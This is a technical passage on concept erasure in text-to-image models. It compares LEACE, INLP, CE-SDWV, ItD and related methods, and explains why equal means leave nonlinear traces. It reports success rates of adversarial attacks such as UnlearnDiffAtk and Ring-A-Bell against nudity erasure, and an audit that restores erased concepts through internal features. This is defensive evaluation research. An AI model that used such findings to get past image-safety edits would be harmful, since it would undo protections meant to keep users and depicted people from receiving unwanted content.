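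Suppose n measures how prominently a person appears in a prompt and has an average of zero. Concept prompts have the embedding (n + 1, n) and neutral prompts have (n − 1, n), in equal numbers, so δ is (2, 0). With n = 3, the concept prompt is (4, 3) and the matching neutral prompt is (2, 3).

| Edit | Concept prompt (4, 3) becomes | Neutral prompt (2, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection along δ | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
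| INLP, first round | (3.5, 3.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| INLP, second round | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

If n varies widely, the best linear classifier uses the first coordinate minus the second, which depends only on the concept. INLP projects out this direction, but the class means still differ, so it needs a second round, which deletes everything that is left. Orthogonal projection makes the twins identical but also deletes the information about the person from the first coordinate. LEACE uses the second coordinate to restore that information.

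Correcting for correlations also matters in real models. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with SAL, a similar method that doesn't make this correction. Removing random directions had no visible effect on the loss.

LEACE needs neutral prompts as well as concept prompts. If every prompt contains the concept, the labels are constant, so the embeddings can't covary with them and the formula removes nothing. The result depends on which neutral prompts one chooses, as it does for the other methods that contrast prompts.

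The formula as it stands would be a poor choice for an image model, because it moves both groups to their common mean. In the example, it moves the neutral prompt halfway towards the concept. Adding the same constant to every edited embedding can fix this while keeping the means equal. Here, adding (−1, 0) to both results gives (2, 3), so the neutral prompt keeps its original embedding and the concept prompt gets that same embedding.

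### Why singular vectors may miss the difference

After a projection with basis V, the means of the concept and neutral prompts differ by

δ − V Vᵀδ

This is zero only if δ lies in the span of V. SVD on concept prompts doesn't use the neutral mean, so the span of its leading directions isn't guaranteed to contain δ. In the earlier three-axis example, SVD without centring reduced the distance between the means only from 3 to 2.87.

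Removing more directions can make the two groups' means equal, but it can also delete the average neutral embedding. Without centring, the leading directions often contain most of the mean concept embedding. If their span contains all of it and also contains δ, it must contain the neutral mean, which is the concept mean minus δ. The edit then equalises the means by deleting both. Comparing the average edited embeddings of concept prompts and matched neutral prompts would show how close SAFER or CE-SDWV comes to equal means, and how much it damages neutral prompts.

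Each prompt has 77 vectors, one per position. If the means are equal at every position, they are also equal for the whole sequence, so the theorem covers predictors that weigh each position differently. Equalising only the average over all positions doesn't guarantee this, because opposite differences at different positions can cancel out.

Equalising the means alone doesn't protect retained concepts either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that keeps the means equal while preserving how the embeddings vary with another label. In an image model, that label could mark a retained concept, and SPLINCE would then resemble the protected projections used to preserve neighbouring concepts.

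### What equal means leave behind

Equal means don't prevent a nonlinear rule from recognising the concept. Suppose that the first coordinate of an embedding is 1 for photos and −1 for paintings, and that nudity affects the second coordinate in opposite ways:

| Prompt | Embedding | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Nude photo | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Nude painting | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clothed photo | (1, −1) | −1 |
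| Clothed painting | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The nude prompts and the clothed prompts have the same mean, (0, 0), so LEACE would make no change, even though the product of the coordinates separates the two groups perfectly.

Even a linear rule can be more accurate than chance here. Predicting nudity whenever the coordinates add up to more than 1 is right for three of the four prompts, compared with two for a constant guess. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error rate isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks pairs of examples. If concept prompts score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and neutral prompts all score 0, the means are equal, but the concept prompt ranks higher in 75% of pairs.

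The example also shows that an overall average can hide a difference within groups. Among photos alone, the second coordinate identifies nudity without any multiplication. Something similar may have happened when Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies. They measured how much more often a classifier recognised a person's profession correctly for one gender than for the other. The edit reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings. Men and women may have had the same mean overall but still differed within individual professions.

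The denoiser could in principle use such traces, because it is nonlinear. Its attention layers multiply quantities computed from the text and the image, and its other layers also apply nonlinear functions. The theorem shows that the traces may exist, but it does not show that the denoiser uses them. The denoiser learned from unedited embeddings, so its training did not reward detecting a code that appears only after an edit.

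The last blocks of the text encoder are also nonlinear and can turn the product in the example into an ordinary direction. ItD acts after the ninth block, so equal means there don't guarantee equal means in the finished text embedding. Belrose and colleagues handle this in language models by fitting LEACE to each layer in turn, using activations that already include the earlier edits.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against nonlinear classifiers in general, without destroying other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that edits designed against one family of nonlinear classifiers don't generalise well to others. The bound in *TEA* would limit how often the concept appears in images, but it requires a broad class of classifiers to fail, and LEACE guarantees only that linear ones do.

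### Adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts cover wordings that ordinary test sets leave out. Tian et al. and Tu et al. both report results for UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity with Stable Diffusion v1.4, and Tu et al. also report results for Ring-A-Bell. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| CE-SDWV | 8.47% | 0.85% |
| SalUn | 11.27% | 0.00% |
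| ItD | 12.61% | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 0.00% |
| MACE | 66.90% | 0.43% |
| UCE | 79.58% | – |

CE-SDWV and ItD resist the first attack much better than MACE and UCE. Their lead over AdvUnlearn is smaller, but AdvUnlearn and SalUn damage ordinary images more. On everyday captions, CE-SDWV has an FID of 16.97, compared with 19.34 for AdvUnlearn and 33.62 for SalUn. EDiff, a fine-tuning method, has an attack success rate of only 2.11%, but its FID is 233, and attacks will also fail on a model that has largely lost the ability to generate images.

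The difference between CE-SDWV and ItD is too small to rank them. Tu and colleagues used only 142 I2P prompts, so each rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The number of prompts may also vary slightly between methods. AdvUnlearn's 21.13% corresponds to 30 successes out of 142, but no whole number out of 142 gives 8.47% or 12.61%.

Ring-A-Bell almost never succeeds against MACE, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds two times out of three. The tests may use different prompts and success criteria, but they still show that a method can withstand one attack and fail against another.

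It also matters whether the attacker knows the defence. An attack developed against the original model tests whether the edit can handle unfamiliar wording. It is much more demanding to test the edit with an attack tailored to the edited model, which shows whether someone who studies the edit can get around it. Ring-A-Bell is a black-box attack and assumes no access to the defended model. Tu and colleagues don't say whether they tailored UnlearnDiffAtk to CE-SDWV, and the main text of ItD's paper doesn't specify whether the attacker knew about the gate.

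This gap matters for both methods because CE-SDWV recomputes its edit for every prompt and ItD's gate makes a yes-or-no decision. An attack that ignores these steps, or can't search through them effectively, may fail even though a successful prompt exists. The low attack success rates are therefore encouraging evidence that the methods resist attackers who don't adapt to these steps, but weak evidence about those who do.

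### An audit of features before and after erasure

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked inside the denoiser as well as at the images it produces. They audited UCE, MACE, SPEED, SDErasure and two variants of ESD on Stable Diffusion v1.4. All of these methods change the denoiser's weights and leave the text encoder unchanged. The 13 target concepts were four kinds of object, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

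Before looking for hidden traces, the researchers checked whether each erasure worked for ordinary prompts. In 21% of the 15,600 cases, both the original and the edited model drew the concept clearly. The researchers excluded 11 of the 78 combinations of method and concept, seven of which used SPEED, because too few successful erasures remained.

For the other 67, they ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with a dog. They trained SAEs on the original model's activations and used them to encode the activations of both models. For each feature, they averaged the difference in activation between the two prompts and computed

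persistence = difference in the edited model / difference in the original model

Persistence is limited to between 0 and 1. A feature whose difference fell from 0.8 to 0.2 would have a persistence of 0.25. The main results compare what happens when different sets of features carry part of the original model's response to the concept into the edited model. They don't give the overall share of features that persist.

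One set contained concept features that the erasure had weakened, and another contained those that had persisted. As a control, the researchers assigned the same values to an equal number of other features chosen at random. The prompts and the edited weights stayed the same. A combination counted as recovered if a detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often than with the control and the difference was significant.

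| Features supplied | Average share of images with the concept | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened by the erasure | 22% | 22 of 67 |
| Persisting after the erasure | 4% | 3 of 67 |
| Random control | 2% | – |

In this test, the weakened features bring the concept back far more often than the persisting ones, which do little better than random features. This makes sense because the edited model already had the persisting features and still didn't draw the concept. Features that still respond to "cat" are therefore poor evidence, on their own, that a model can easily be made to draw cats again.

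With a second rule for choosing where to intervene, the weakened features recovered 37 combinations, and taking the better result of the two rules gives 40 out of 67. Recovery was common for objects and nudity (26 of 28) but not for styles (5 of 19) or copyrighted concepts (9 of 20). For styles, a single direction worked better than sparse features. This direction, the average difference between activations with and without the style, restored the style in 37% of images, compared with 24% for the weakened features. A style may therefore involve many small changes that a short list of features doesn't capture.

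These recovery rates are probably too high. Shi and colleagues call the main comparison exploratory because results on the test images influenced some of their choices. Counting the better of two rules also tends to raise the rates. After UCE had erased cats, they reappeared in 76% of images in the original test. In a new test with the procedure fixed in advance, cats reappeared in only 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the control.

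Detectors can also wrongly count fragments as the full concept. Some images contained cat fur but no cat. Adding the label "a pointillist painting" to the style classifier reduced the share of images it identified as Seurat's style from 94% to 19% for one variant of ESD, but only from 88% to 75% for the original model. Human judgments were more favourable in a sample of cat images. Three raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images with the weakened features and in 1 of 20 control images.

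Successful recovery shows that the edited denoiser can still turn a suitable signal into a picture of the concept. The audit supplied the missing information from the original model, so recovery doesn't show that the edited model had stored it. The supplied direction could even produce the concept when the prompt was for something else.

### Images, embeddings and weights

"Erased" can mean that the concept is absent from images for ordinary prompts, undetectable in the embedding, or absent from the weights. The usual tests support different claims:

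| Test | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the concept in images from ordinary prompts | Absence from images for similar prompts | Unusual prompts, the embedding and the weights |
| Synonyms and adversarial prompts | Absence from images for a wider range of prompts | Stronger attacks, the embedding and the weights |
| Training a linear classifier on edited embeddings | No usable linear trace in the embedding | Nonlinear traces and the weights |
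| Training nonlinear classifiers on edited embeddings | No trace that these classifiers can find | Other classifiers and the weights |
| Trying to restore the concept by changing activations or fine-tuning | Limited evidence of absence from the weights, if the attempts fail | Other ways to restore it |

SAFER's good results on synonyms support a claim about images, but they don't show that the embeddings of "jet" and "airplane" have lost their meaning.

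Concept Steerers reduces nudity to 0.36% of I2P images, but the concept remains just as detectable in the embeddings at the block where the method acts. The method adds the same vectors to every prompt's embedding, so the means of nudity prompts and neutral prompts move by the same amount and the distance between them doesn't change. Subtracting the vectors would restore every embedding.

ItD may even make some targets easier to detect. Its negative factors reverse the target's features instead of setting them to zero, which could give edited prompts an unusual embedding that a classifier can recognise. This wouldn't matter to a user who only wants to avoid certain images, but it would if a company claimed that the edited embedding no longer revealed which concept the prompt had named.

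CE-SDWV and ItD leave the denoiser's weights unchanged, so no test is needed to show that the claim about weights is false for them. For methods that do change the weights, a concept's return after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures is stronger evidence of stored knowledge than the audit's recoveries, because the unrelated pictures don't show the concept. When the pictures do show it, the model may be learning it again. A model trained from the start without the concept would be a useful comparison. If the edited model needed much less help to recover the concept than that model needed to learn it, some knowledge of the concept must have remained in the edited model's weights.
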